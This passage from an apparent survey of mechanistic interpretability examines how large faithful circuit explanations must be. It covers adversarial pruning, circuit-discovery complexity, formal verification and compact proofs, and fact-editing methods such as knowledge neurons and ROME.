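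This account is partly right. When the researchers removed the last layer's output subcomponent from the full model, its top prediction changed to "his". With only the six subcomponents, the model also predicted "her" after "The lady lost". Plain pruning on the prince prompt gave another set of six that seemed less specific to one gender. With only this second set, the model predicted "his" even after "The princess lost", so "his" may be the default.

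However, none of the six subcomponents for "her" comes from a query or key matrix. With all the query and key subcomponents removed, every attention score is zero and each head attends equally to all three tokens. Equal attention is enough here because only "princess" has anything relevant to copy, but the six subcomponents don't explain how the model finds the right word in a longer text. Drori's pruned circuit for pronouns didn't explain this either.

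The bracket-closing example gives stronger evidence that plain pruning leaves out subcomponents the model needs. After "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Plain pruning kept 14 subcomponents and adversarial pruning kept 158. In the circuit of 14, information about the opening bracket reaches "v" through the third layer's attention, and the second layer's attention isn't used. But when Braun and colleagues ablated the few second-layer attention output subcomponents that the circuit of 158 uses at "v", leaving the rest of the full model intact, the probability of ">" fell to 0.015. This was an ordinary ablation, so an unrealistic adversary can't explain the result.

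They also removed the second layer's attention outputs from the 158-part circuit. When the circuit ran alone, the probability of ">" stayed at about 1.000, so by the usual test of a circuit these outputs would have counted as unnecessary. Under adversarial masks, the probability fell to 0.021, in line with the result in the full model.

The gap between 6 and 150 may still be exaggerated, because the penalty on circuit size for the princess prompt was about 11 times as strong for plain pruning as for adversarial pruning. But for the bracket prompt it was only twice as strong, and the gap was nearly as large. The 150 is not an upper limit either, because the adversary took only four steps to find harmful combinations. Those steps had already reduced "her" from 0.586 to 0.443, and searches with more steps did far more damage to the decomposition as a whole.

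Some of the 150 or so subcomponents probably have little to do with the question. In the bracket circuit, for example, one subcomponent in the last layer's attention is essential, apparently because it sets the typical size of the activations. Like a super weight, it is necessary for the prediction but doesn't explain it. Removing every other subcomponent from that layer's attention output only lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.498.

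The choice of unit also makes a large difference. Specifying the six subcomponents for "her" takes about 18,000 numbers, equal to 0.07% of the 28 million weights in the model's layers. But each subcomponent is spread over a whole matrix, and the six matrices contain 37.5% of those weights. Neither percentage is comparable with a count of heads or neurons.

### How a small circuit can beat the full model

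The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 because some of its subcomponents promote other continuations, and a small circuit can leave those out. The log-odds of "her" (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of everything else) are 0.35 in the full model and 2.14 in the circuit of six subcomponents. Together, the removed subcomponents therefore lower the log-odds by about 1.8.

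That total can hide much larger effects that cancel out. Suppose some of the removed parts lower the log-odds by 6 by promoting other words, while the rest raise them by 4.2 by suppressing those words. Removing all of them gives the small circuit's confident answer. Removing only the parts that suppress other words lowers the log-odds to about −3.9 and the probability of "her" to 2%. Cancellation like this would explain why the six-part circuit does so well alone but fails completely under adversarial masks. Braun and colleagues also say that the six parts fail to suppress the pathways for other outputs.

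A circuit that gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does is not a faithful copy of the model. If we group all other words together, the KL divergence from the full model to the six-part circuit is 0.32 nats. For the 150-part circuit running alone, it is at least 2.4 nats, because a probability of 1.000 for "her" leaves almost nothing for the other words. So the larger circuit is much harder to break, but it copies the model's prediction less well. Both kinds of pruning selected for a high probability of "her", not for a match with the model's distribution. They therefore explain what supports "her", but not why the model gave it a probability of only 59%.

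### How much robustness to demand

Demanding that no combination of removals should matter can make an explanation far too long. Superposition means that circuits with no role on a prompt still interfere slightly with the ones in use. Suppose a model has 10,000 such circuits, and each shifts the logit difference by 0.005 in a random direction. Together they typically shift it by only about

$$0.005 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.5$$

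because most of the shifts cancel. But an adversary could keep the 5,000 or so that push upwards and remove the others, for a total shift of about 25. To keep the worst case down to 0.5, we could call only about 200 of the circuits unimportant. The other 9,800 would have to go into the explanation, even though each one contributes nothing but noise.

Braun and colleagues would rather not count such circuits as part of the mechanism, so they made the adversary use the same masks on all 128 texts when they tested the whole decomposition. This safeguard is much weaker for a circuit pruned on a single prompt, because the masks only have to work on that prompt. Some of the 150 subcomponents may therefore be there only to resist noise specific to "The princess lost". Running the same adversary on many sentences about princesses, queens and ladies would help separate these from the subcomponents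 the model regularly needs.

Braun and colleagues have no fully satisfying rule for how much robustness to require. They suggest considering which removals someone would actually want to make, and on which texts. If a decomposition is robust to nearly all of those, a few rare exceptions may not matter. They concede that a description without the interfering circuits is only mostly faithful, but think that making it so much shorter is usually worth a small loss of accuracy.

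Another practical check is to combine explanations of different prompts, which VPD is meant to allow. The circuits for "princess" and "prince" share 95 subcomponents at the same positions, so the combined circuit has 215. With all 215 included, the model should still predict "her" for the "princess" prompt and "his" for the "prince" prompt. A failure here would be more worrying than one caused by a combination that only an optimiser could find.

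### An in-context learning circuit with 189 heads

Larger models raise the same problems. Gao and Gao studied how Qwen3-4B labels a sentence after seeing a dozen labelled examples. The labels were arbitrary, either symbols such as "foo" and "bar" or rare words such as "zorp" and "quil". The score was the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label.

The first search found three groups of attention heads. Heads in the first group write the class of each example sentence into the position of its label. Heads in the second, called readers, attend from the end of the prompt to labels whose sentences match the new one. Heads in the third, called brakes, make the model less likely to output whichever label came last. A later search added a few more heads, bringing the circuit to 79 of the model's 1,152.

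To test it, they replaced the output of every other head at the last position with its output on another prompt that used the same two labels. These are the resulting scores, calculated from the differences that they report:

| Heads kept at the last position | Symbol labels | Rare-word labels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 in the circuit | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Random set of about the same size | −0.10 | 0.16 |
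| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| 189 in the final circuit | 1.44 | 2.40 |

Gao and Gao say that the 79 heads keep about 60% of the score on both kinds of label, but the figures in the table give 49% for symbols and 59% for rare words as plain ratios, or 59% and 51% after normalisation. Either way, the circuit does much better than a random set of heads from the same layers, which does about as well as no heads.

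The other 110 heads became part of the circuit when the researchers switched to meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food". On prompts with symbols, these heads attend to the same places but barely affect the answer. The size of the circuit therefore depends on the prompts it has to cover, even though the task of copying the matching label stays the same.

With all 189 heads in the circuit, the normalised score is about 230% on both kinds of label, mainly because many heads outside the circuit normally lower the score. Replacing the remaining heads in layers 20 to 27 raised the score by 0.40 on symbols and 0.99 on rare words, and replacing those in the last eight layers had a similar effect. Gao and Gao consider the circuit complete within the layers that carry out the task. It is sufficient for the right answer, but it isn't complete by Wang and colleagues' definition, because its score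 is further from the full model's than the score with no heads is.

The results also depend on the reference values that replace the heads' outputs. When Gao and Gao used averages over ordinary text, an earlier version of the circuit did no better than a random set or an empty one. Those averages were about 2.5 times as far from the heads' real outputs as averages over similar prompts, and substituting them for the outputs of a thousand heads gave the late layers an input unlike any they normally receive. Gao and Gao's first version of the test also mistakenly mixed prompts with different pairs of labels, which moved the results by up to a nat in either direction.

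With meaningful labels, the score can be split into a part that follows the examples and a part that follows the meanings of the words. The 189 heads kept 94% of the part that follows the examples when the replacement values came from another prompt, and 134% when they were averages.

The other controls are good. The researchers tested each group of heads on new prompts that they hadn't used to select it, and compared it with random heads from the same layers. Removing 20 readers lowered the score by 0.74, whereas removing 20 random heads raised it by 0.02. They repeated the circuit test on two other models, where circuits of 122 and 163 heads also scored at least as high as the full models on arbitrary labels.

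But the test covers only part of the computation. It replaces heads only at the last position, so every head still works normally on the examples, and it leaves the late MLPs intact. It shows that the chosen heads can extract the answer from information the whole model has computed. The researchers rely on other interventions to explain how the model computes that information. They also didn't run the looser minimality test, so some of the 189 heads may be unnecessary. The task is narrow, with two classes, short sentences and at most 12 examples in the main experiments.

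The circuit can't be very small, because no head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a score of 1.3 needs direct contributions from at least seven heads. In practice, when the researchers changed the class of the new sentence, 14 heads accounted for half of the direct change in the answer and 46 for 80%. They also tested whether a few stronger readers could replace many. Removing 17 of the 20 readers lowered the score by 0.89 on rare words. Multiplying the outputs of the remaining three by four recovered only about half of this, and multiplying by eight made things worse. The 17 removed readers must therefore supply something that the other three lack.

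### Do short explanations exist?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that anyone can explain a large model briefly enough for a person to understand. They compare neural networks to other complex systems, whose behaviour doesn't reduce to a few simple mechanisms, and prefer to study models from the top down. A model with a terabyte of parameters has room for a vast number of exceptions, and an account that leaves them out may be wrong in the cases where they matter.

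Choosing one pronoun in a four-layer model requires about 150 subcomponents, and even an explanation of that size is not robust. A low-confidence prediction can need just as many. After "< u", the model gives ">" a probability of only 0.119, yet adversarial pruning kept 162 subcomponents.

The usual reply is that an explanation can be useful without being complete. Braun and colleagues propose using a sliding scale instead of dividing subcomponents into important and unimportant. A short description would contain only the subcomponents with the largest effects, and adding more would make it more accurate until it matched the full model. The six subcomponents for "her" could be one of these short descriptions. We can use them to identify two real pathways and make a correct prediction about "The lady lost", but we can't infer from them that the rest of the model doesn't matter.

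An explanation with many parts can also be short if the parts follow a common rule. Gao and Gao found one for how much attention a head pays to the labels that match the new sentence. If $n$ of the $N$ labels match, the proportion is roughly

$$m = \frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L} + (N - n) + r}$$

where $L$ is how strongly the head prefers matching labels and $r$ represents the rest of the prompt. Each head has its own $L$ and $r$. With $L = 2$ and $r = 20$, for example, a head gives 63% of its attention to the matching labels when 6 of 12 match, and 33% when 2 of 12 match.

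After fitting these two numbers on prompts with 12 examples, Gao and Gao could reproduce the attention of 127 of 140 heads to within 0.1. The rule also worked fairly well on prompts with only one example per class, with a median error of 0.07. On prompts with 18 examples, the median error rose to 0.15, and the rule overestimated the attention of more than 90% of the heads. A head's total attention to matching labels was nearly fixed, so additional labels mostly divided up the same amount. The rule is far shorter than a description of 140 separate heads, but finding where it stops working would require experiments on longer prompts.

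## Can the size of an explanation be bounded by proof?

We can prove an upper bound on the size of the smallest circuit by running one that works. If six subcomponents keep the probability of "her" high after "The princess lost", then the smallest circuit that does so has at most six. A lower bound is much harder to prove. To show that the smallest circuit has at least six subcomponents, we have to rule out every set of five or fewer.

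Trying the sets one by one soon becomes impossible. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but they form about $7.7 \times 10^{14}$ sets of ten, and testing them all at a thousand per second would take about 24,000 years. Sometimes we can find a minimum size without testing every set. For Gao and Gao's in-context learning circuit, the limit on what each head directly adds gave a minimum of seven heads. But that minimum doesn't prove that every smaller circuit fails, because a head may write more or less once we replace the others.

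### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether a clever algorithm could avoid this search. They studied multilayer perceptrons, with single neurons as the parts. In their basic problem, the algorithm receives a network $M$, an input $x$ and a size limit $u$, and must find a circuit $C$ such that

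$$|C| \le u \quad\text{and}\quad C(x) = M(x)$$

or report that there isn't one. This problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit takes one run, but unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can find one efficiently in every network. ("Efficiently" means in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.) If the circuit has to match the network on all possible inputs, the problem is complete for a class called $\Sigma_2^p$, which is probably harder still. Even checking a proposed circuit now means searching all the inputs for a counterexample.

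Adolfi and colleagues analysed several other questions about a network:

| Question | On given inputs | On all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a working circuit of at most $u$ neurons? | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Can removing at most $u$ neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do some $k$ neurons include a member of every working circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
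| Can we remove any $k$ neurons from a chosen group without changing the output? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Which neurons respond to one set of inputs but not to another? | Efficient | Open |
| Can we find a working circuit and one neuron it can't lose? | Efficient | Open |

Finding the smallest circuit remains hard even in shallow networks, and even when we look only for small circuits. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest size, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of it. This alone doesn't rule out a looser guarantee, such as a circuit at most ten times the smallest size.

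The question about removing any $k$ neurons resembles the test behind VPD's adversarial masks. We can answer it exactly for a small group, since 20 neurons have only about a million combinations. But VPD treats more than 9,000 subcomponents as unused at each position, which is too many to check every combination, so it uses a gradient-based search that can miss harmful ones.

### Quasi-minimal circuits

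The last question in the table asks for a quasi-minimal circuit. This is a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it. A binary search finds one quickly:

1. Put the neurons in any order. The full network works, and we assume that the empty circuit doesn't.
2. Remove the first half of the list. If the rest still works, remove more. Otherwise, put some back.
3. Keep halving the range until removing the first $m$ neurons is safe but removing the first $m+1$ isn't. Neuron $m+1$ is then essential to the circuit that remains.

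The search takes 14 tests for the 12,288 neurons of the 67-million-parameter model, but the size of its result is little guide to how small an explanation could be. If the output depends only on the first neuron in the list, the search returns the entire network.

Adolfi and colleagues argue that automated methods such as ACDC are better suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits than the smallest ones. ACDC is efficient, so it is unlikely to solve problems that have no efficient solution. They think this helps explain why the circuits that researchers find often contain unnecessary parts or stop matching the model on new inputs.

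### What worst-case hardness leaves open

The hardness results show that no efficient algorithm works on every network, including networks built to encode a difficult puzzle. Trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but say the evidence so far is against it. That evidence is indirect, because current methods could fail on a problem that a better algorithm would solve easily.

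NP-complete problems can sometimes be solved in practice. Adolfi and colleagues point out that we can translate the single-input version into a satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Solvers for such problems often work well. This translation isn't possible for the version that covers all inputs.

The theorems also don't show that explanations must be long. The smallest circuit in a huge network could have three neurons and still be hard to find. The results are relevant to searches through a transformer's MLP neurons, but Adolfi and colleagues didn't analyse attention heads. They also mostly required the circuit's output to equal the network's exactly, and left the effect of allowing some error to future work.

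### Guarantees over ranges of inputs and replacement values

Researchers usually test a circuit on a finite list of inputs with one choice of replacement values. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead proved that circuits work over continuous ranges of both. They used small image networks and defined two guarantees:

- **Input robustness** means that the circuit's score stays within $\delta$ of the full network's for every image whose pixels all lie within $\epsilon$ of the original. The removed parts have fixed values, here zero.
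- **Patching robustness** means that the score on the original image stays within $\delta$ when the removed parts take their values from any image in such a range.

A range contains infinitely many images, so sampling can't prove either guarantee. Hadad and colleagues used a verifier, software that calculates bounds on what each layer can produce and splits the range into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose. It may prove that a forbidden output is impossible, find a counterexample, or run out of time. To compare the circuit with the full network, they joined the two into one larger network and defined the forbidden output as a gap of more than $\delta$ between the two scores.

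They then used greedy removal. Starting with the full network, the algorithm tries removing each part in turn, and leaves it out if the verifier can still prove the guarantee. For comparison, they ran the same search but checked only the original images, three for each circuit. These are the average results for input robustness:

| Network | Parts | Size, original images only | Share robust | Size, verified | Time, verified |
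|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The verified circuits are all robust by construction, so the more informative result is that the guarantee added only about one to three parts on average. The unverified searches took less than a second, but many of their circuits failed, which isn't surprising because the searches didn't use altered images. A search that also sampled some altered images would have been a fairer comparison.

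The figures depend heavily on $\epsilon$ and how robustness is measured. Raising $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.05 for the digit network increased the average size of the verified circuits from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. When circuits only had to keep the correct digit ahead of the runner-up by half the original margin, 73% of the unverified circuits were robust, up from 19%.

Patching robustness gave some smaller circuits. Verified circuits for digits had 17.0 neurons on average, compared with 20.0 for a search that replaced removed neurons with zeros and 19.2 for one that used averages. But the replacement values came from images almost identical to the original, so the removed neurons kept nearly their normal activations. Using such similar images is a much milder test than replacing one name with another in a sentence. If the images could not differ from the original, an empty circuit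 would pass, because every neuron would keep its normal activation. When the images could differ more, within a range of 0.05, the verified circuits grew to 23.2 neurons.

### When nothing can go but a smaller circuit exists

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four standards of minimality using a toy network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. The symbol $\oplus$ denotes the operation that gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are equal. The six parts of the network compute $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and 0. The network combines all six with $\oplus$, and everything cancels except $x_2$, which is the output.

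| Standard | Example | What we know about the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Parts 1 to 5 | It can't lose part 1, but it could lose others |
| Locally minimal | Parts 1, 2 and 3 | It can't lose any single part, but it could lose 2 and 3 together |
| Subset-minimal | Parts 2 and 4 | It can't lose any combination of parts |
| Smallest | Part 1 | No working circuit has fewer parts |

Parts 2 and 4 work together because $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$, and neither works alone. But part 1, which isn't in the circuit, does the job by itself, so the circuit is twice as large as it needs to be. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* found a similar problem with the tests that Wang and colleagues used for indirect object identification. A circuit can pass their tests for faithfulness, completeness and minimality and still contain a smaller circuit that passes all three.

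For the 34 neurons of the digit network, binary search needs about 6 tests and one greedy pass needs 34. Repeating the greedy pass until no single neuron can be removed takes up to 595 tests and guarantees local minimality. A single pass guarantees subset-minimality if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. In that case, a part that couldn't be removed from a larger circuit also can't be removed from the smaller circuits that the search reaches later.

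Ordinary ablation isn't monotonic, because adding only one of two parts that cancel each other out can break a working circuit. Hadad and colleagues proved that requiring input and patching robustness together gives a monotonic test under two conditions. First, the range of images used for replacement values must include the range of inputs. Second, if some parts take their activations from one image and the rest from another, a single image in the range must produce the same mixture. Adding a part to the circuit then only restores a value that the test already allowed. The second condition is demanding, since neurons in the same layer all respond to the same image. VPD's masks meet a similar requirement automatically, because marking another subcomponent as important only shrinks the set of masks that an ideal adversary could use.

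A monotonic test also lets us find a lower bound on circuit size without checking every small circuit. Hadad and colleagues call a set of parts a blocking set if removing it from the full network breaks the network. Every working circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set, because otherwise we could add parts until only the blocking set was missing, and the result would still work. If {1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5} are blocking sets, any working circuit has at least three parts. In general, the size of the smallest set that includes a member of every known blocking set is a lower bound. If that set also passes the test, no working circuit is smaller.

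Hadad and colleagues tried this on the digit network with 50 images. There are 6,579 sets of up to three neurons, and each test could take up to 30 seconds. None of the circuits they found was smaller than the lower bound. In some runs, greedy removal reached the bound, which proves that the circuit was the smallest possible, provided the test was monotonic. In other runs, the circuit was larger than the bound.

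### Compact proofs of accuracy

Another way to bound an explanation is to use it to prove something about the whole model's performance. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for Max-of-K, a task in which a transformer reads $K$ numbers and should output the largest. Their main models read four numbers from 0 to 63 and had one attention head, a 32-dimensional residual stream, no MLPs or normalisation, and about 8,300 parameters. Accuracy averaged 99.92% across 151 trained models.

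The models all solve the task in roughly the same way. The QK circuit gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, and the OV circuit copies what the head attends to. With the input 40, 39, 39, 39, the 40 gets about 53% of the attention and the three 39s share 47%, so the model should output 40 by a narrow margin.

A proof here is a program that calculates a number from the model's weights, and an argument that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy. Its length is roughly the number of operations the program performs. Running the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs gives the exact accuracy, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with input length. At the other extreme, a proof that the accuracy is at least zero requires no computation but is useless.

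Gross and colleagues designed 102 strategies, mostly between these extremes. One strategy checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. They proved that if the model is right on all such sequences made from the numbers in an input, it is also right on that input. Shorter proofs bound different parts of the model separately and assume the worst case for how those parts combine.

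| Strategy | Operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Bound parts separately, with a correction | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Bound parts separately, without the correction | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The correction deals with variables that two parts of the score share. Suppose the score is $f(y) + g(y)$, where $f$ is 0 if $y = 1$ and 10 if $y = 2$, and $g$ is the reverse. The score is always 10, but adding the separate minimums gives 0 because they use different values of $y$. In the real model, $g$ also depends slightly on another variable. The program therefore averages $g$ for each $y$, adds that average to $f$, and treats only the small remainder separately.

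Shorter proofs also left fewer numbers to fill in by measurement, which Gross and colleagues take as a sign that these proofs rely on more understanding of the model. The bounds were tighter in models whose QK circuit was closer to what the explanation assumes, a single pattern of attending to larger numbers. The gap between a bound of 70% and a model's actual accuracy of 99.92% therefore mainly shows how much accuracy the explanation can't yet account for. The length of a known proof of 95% accuracy is only an upper bound on the length needed, because a shorter proof may exist.

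### Errors without structure

Gross and colleagues identify small, unexplained errors as the main obstacle to larger proofs. The simple pattern in the QK circuit closely approximates the product of several matrices. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof could no longer guarantee any useful accuracy. Depth could make this much worse. If the bound allows each layer to triple an error, ten layers could multiply it by 59,049, even if the real error hardly grows.

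Interference between features creates the same kind of difficulty. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic estimates of what typically happens, and cite Christiano, Neyman and Xu's *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). These estimates treat quantities as independent until there is a reason not to. For many small errors in random directions, this gives the typical total, in which most of the errors cancel, instead of the worst-case total.

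Such an estimate could stay useful in a large model, but it isn't a guarantee. An unusual prompt might make the errors reinforce each other, and the estimate would then be wrong in the cases where safety matters most. Gross and colleagues propose it as future work and didn't test it. Work on proofs has also continued. Hadad and colleagues cite a verified account of networks trained on group operations, published by Wu, Jaburi, Gross and colleagues in 2025.

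### What a sample of prompts can certify

Statistical tests are easier to apply to language models. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier research. The synthetic circuits, which researchers had built into a model by hand, came close to the ideal, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. The synthetic circuits are a useful control because they show that a circuit can pass the tests when the explanation is right.

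A simple calculation shows what a sample can prove. Suppose a circuit predicts the same top token as the full model on 3,000 randomly chosen prompts. If it really failed on one prompt in 1,000, the chance of this result would be

$$(1 - 0.001)^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

so we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. But we have to choose the circuit before seeing the prompts. If we had used the same prompts to search through all $7.7 \times 10^{14}$ sets of ten heads, we could claim only that the failure rate is below about 1.2%. Testing the chosen circuit on new prompts avoids this penalty.

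The result also applies only to prompts of the kind we sampled. For example, sampling more prompts with names of opposite genders would not have revealed the wrong rule in Drori's pruned pronoun circuits. Sampling doesn't help much with lower bounds either, because one prompt may rule out one small circuit, but every other small circuit still needs its own counterexample.

### Which guarantees exist for language models

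Running a circuit on one prompt with fixed replacement values proves what it outputs in that case, apart from rounding error. Sampling from a defined population of prompts can put an upper bound on the circuit's failure rate at a chosen level of confidence. If either method shows that a circuit meets the chosen standard, the smallest circuit that meets it can be no larger, although the bound from sampling could be wrong.

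The stronger guarantees don't yet cover language models. Hadad and colleagues say that verifiers can handle image networks with millions of parameters but that transformers remain a major challenge. Gross and colleagues studied transformers, but only tiny ones without the MLPs and normalisation that real language models use. Neither group proved that a circuit in a language model works for every prompt in a broad class, or that it is the smallest circuit that does.

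Blocking sets might be the most practical route to a lower bound. GPT-2 small has only about 498,000 sets of up to three heads, so a computer could test them all on one prompt. However, the bound would be valid only if the test were monotonic, and ordinary ablation isn't. Backup heads would also weaken the bound. The name movers account for much of the intact model's behaviour, but by most standards they don't form a blocking set, because their backups take over when we remove them.

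## Does locating a behaviour show where to edit it?

Researchers can test an attribution by changing the weights it identifies, though they can't yet prove much about a language model's circuits. If those weights produce the behaviour, the edit should change that behaviour and little else. Such edits also have practical uses, like correcting an outdated fact or removing somebody's phone number.

A successful edit is limited evidence that the edited weights produced the original behaviour, because the edit may add a new mechanism that overrides the old one. Suppose a model completes "The Autonomous University of Madrid is in" with "Spain" because weights in layer 15 add 5 to the logit of "Spain" relative to "Sweden". An edit in layer 20 that subtracts 8 from this difference makes the model output "Sweden" by a margin of 3, but the weights in layer 15 still add their 5. The edit shows that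 layer 20 can control the answer, even though the original answer came from layer 15. To support an attribution, an edit should work better at the proposed location than at other locations of the same size. A failed edit doesn't rule out the proposed location, because the edit may be badly designed or a backup mechanism may produce the behaviour instead.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, 2021) looked for facts in BERT's 36,864 MLP neurons. They gave the model sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is __" and scored each neuron with integrated gradients, raising its activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps. Some high-scoring neurons might respond only to grammar or to a particular word, so the researchers kept those that scored highly on most wordings of a fact.

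This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, partly because the researchers adjusted the cut-off until the average was between two and five. Facts about different relations, such as capitals and birthplaces, shared almost no neurons. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The neurons therefore contribute to the answer, but most of its probability remains when they are set to zero.

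To change a fact, Dai and colleagues subtracted the old answer's word embedding from each selected neuron's output row and added eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became the top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons, which shows that the choice of neurons matters. But the edit writes the new answer directly into the output rows, so it may work with any neurons that activate on the right prompt, even if they didn't supply the old answer.

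"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" also tried to erase whole relations by setting the output rows of 20 neurons to zero. Perplexity on prompts about birthplaces roughly doubled, from 1,450 to 2,996, but rose by only 1.1% on other relations. For work locations, it rose from 58 to 140, and by 10.1% on other relations.

### Causal tracing and ROME

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) located facts through activations, then tested the location by editing weights. Their method for the first stage, causal tracing, is denoising that uses a noisy version of the prompt instead of a second prompt. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely. They then restored activations from the normal run to see how much of its probability returned.

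In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the residual stream in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs brought back up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only up to 1.6. When the researchers held the MLP outputs at their noisy values, restoring the stream in the lowest layers no longer helped. They concluded that middle-layer MLPs retrieve facts while processing the end of the subject's name, and that later attention layers copy the result to the end of the prompt.

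That is why their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes a middle MLP. It treats the MLP's second matrix $W$ as a memory that turns neuron activations $k$ into an output $kW$. Let $k_*$ be the average neuron activations at the end of the subject's name. Gradient descent finds an output $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer without changing much else that it predicts about the subject. ROME then sets

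$$W' = W + \frac{(C^{-1}k_*^\top)\,(v_* - k_*W)}{k_*\,C^{-1}k_*^\top}$$

where $C$ is proportional to the average of $k^\top k$ over Wikipedia text. Multiplying by $k_*$ gives $k_*W' = v_*$, so the edited matrix produces the desired output for this subject. Of all the changes that achieve this, ROME's has the smallest average squared effect on the matrix's output for ordinary text.

For example, suppose the subject activates two neurons equally, $k_* = (1, 1)$. On other text, the neurons are uncorrelated and have mean squared activations of 4 and 1. ROME puts 20% of the required change into the first neuron's output row and 80% into the second's, because changing the first row would alter the layer's output on other text more.

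Meng and colleagues tested this on CounterFact, a set of false statements for the model to adopt. They counted how often the model preferred the false answer to the true one, and whether it still preferred the true answer for similar subjects:

| Method, on GPT-2 XL | False answer preferred | Also when reworded | Similar subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
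| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Ordinary training of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The knowledge neurons method barely changed the model's answers, but Dai and colleagues had designed it for BERT. Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. On average, it worked best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, which matched the causal tracing results. They took this as evidence that they had identified where and how the model stores facts.

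ROME's edits work in only one direction. Changing the city the model gives for the Space Needle doesn't change the landmark it names for Seattle, which requires a second edit. ROME therefore changes how the model responds to a name, and the whole fact may not be stored in any single place.

### Does tracing predict where edits work?

A match between averages doesn't show that each fact is easiest to edit where tracing locates it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this for 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Causal tracing placed many of the facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, but ROME and its successor MEMIT edit layers between 4 and 9.

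For each fact and layer, Hase and colleagues measured how much of the right answer's probability returned when they restored five neighbouring MLP layers. They then edited the layer with ROME and scored the edit by

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. If tracing showed where to edit, the two measures should have risen together. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, their correlation was −0.13. Across the tested layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

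The increase is tiny partly because ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got the same result when they scored rewordings and similar subjects, and when they used another model and another dataset. Across several editing methods and tasks, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, which left plenty for tracing to explain, but tracing never explained more than another 3.2%.

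They also changed the editing task to make it more like causal tracing. Instead of inserting a false answer, they tried to erase the true one, strengthen it, or restore the model's output from when the name was noisy. Tracing still hardly helped, which is most surprising for erasure, where the location of the old fact should matter. They found a clearer relation only when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise in the name, but even there tracing explained just 3% more of the variation.

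### Why the two can differ

Hase and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so. If so, an edit to another layer could override what the original layers contribute. ROME's formula fits this explanation, because it adds a rank-one matrix to $W$ and leaves the original as a separate term. According to *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), the added matrix can reveal which layer was edited. But Hase and colleagues also point out that swapping layers can badly damage a transformer, so layers are not fully interchangeable.

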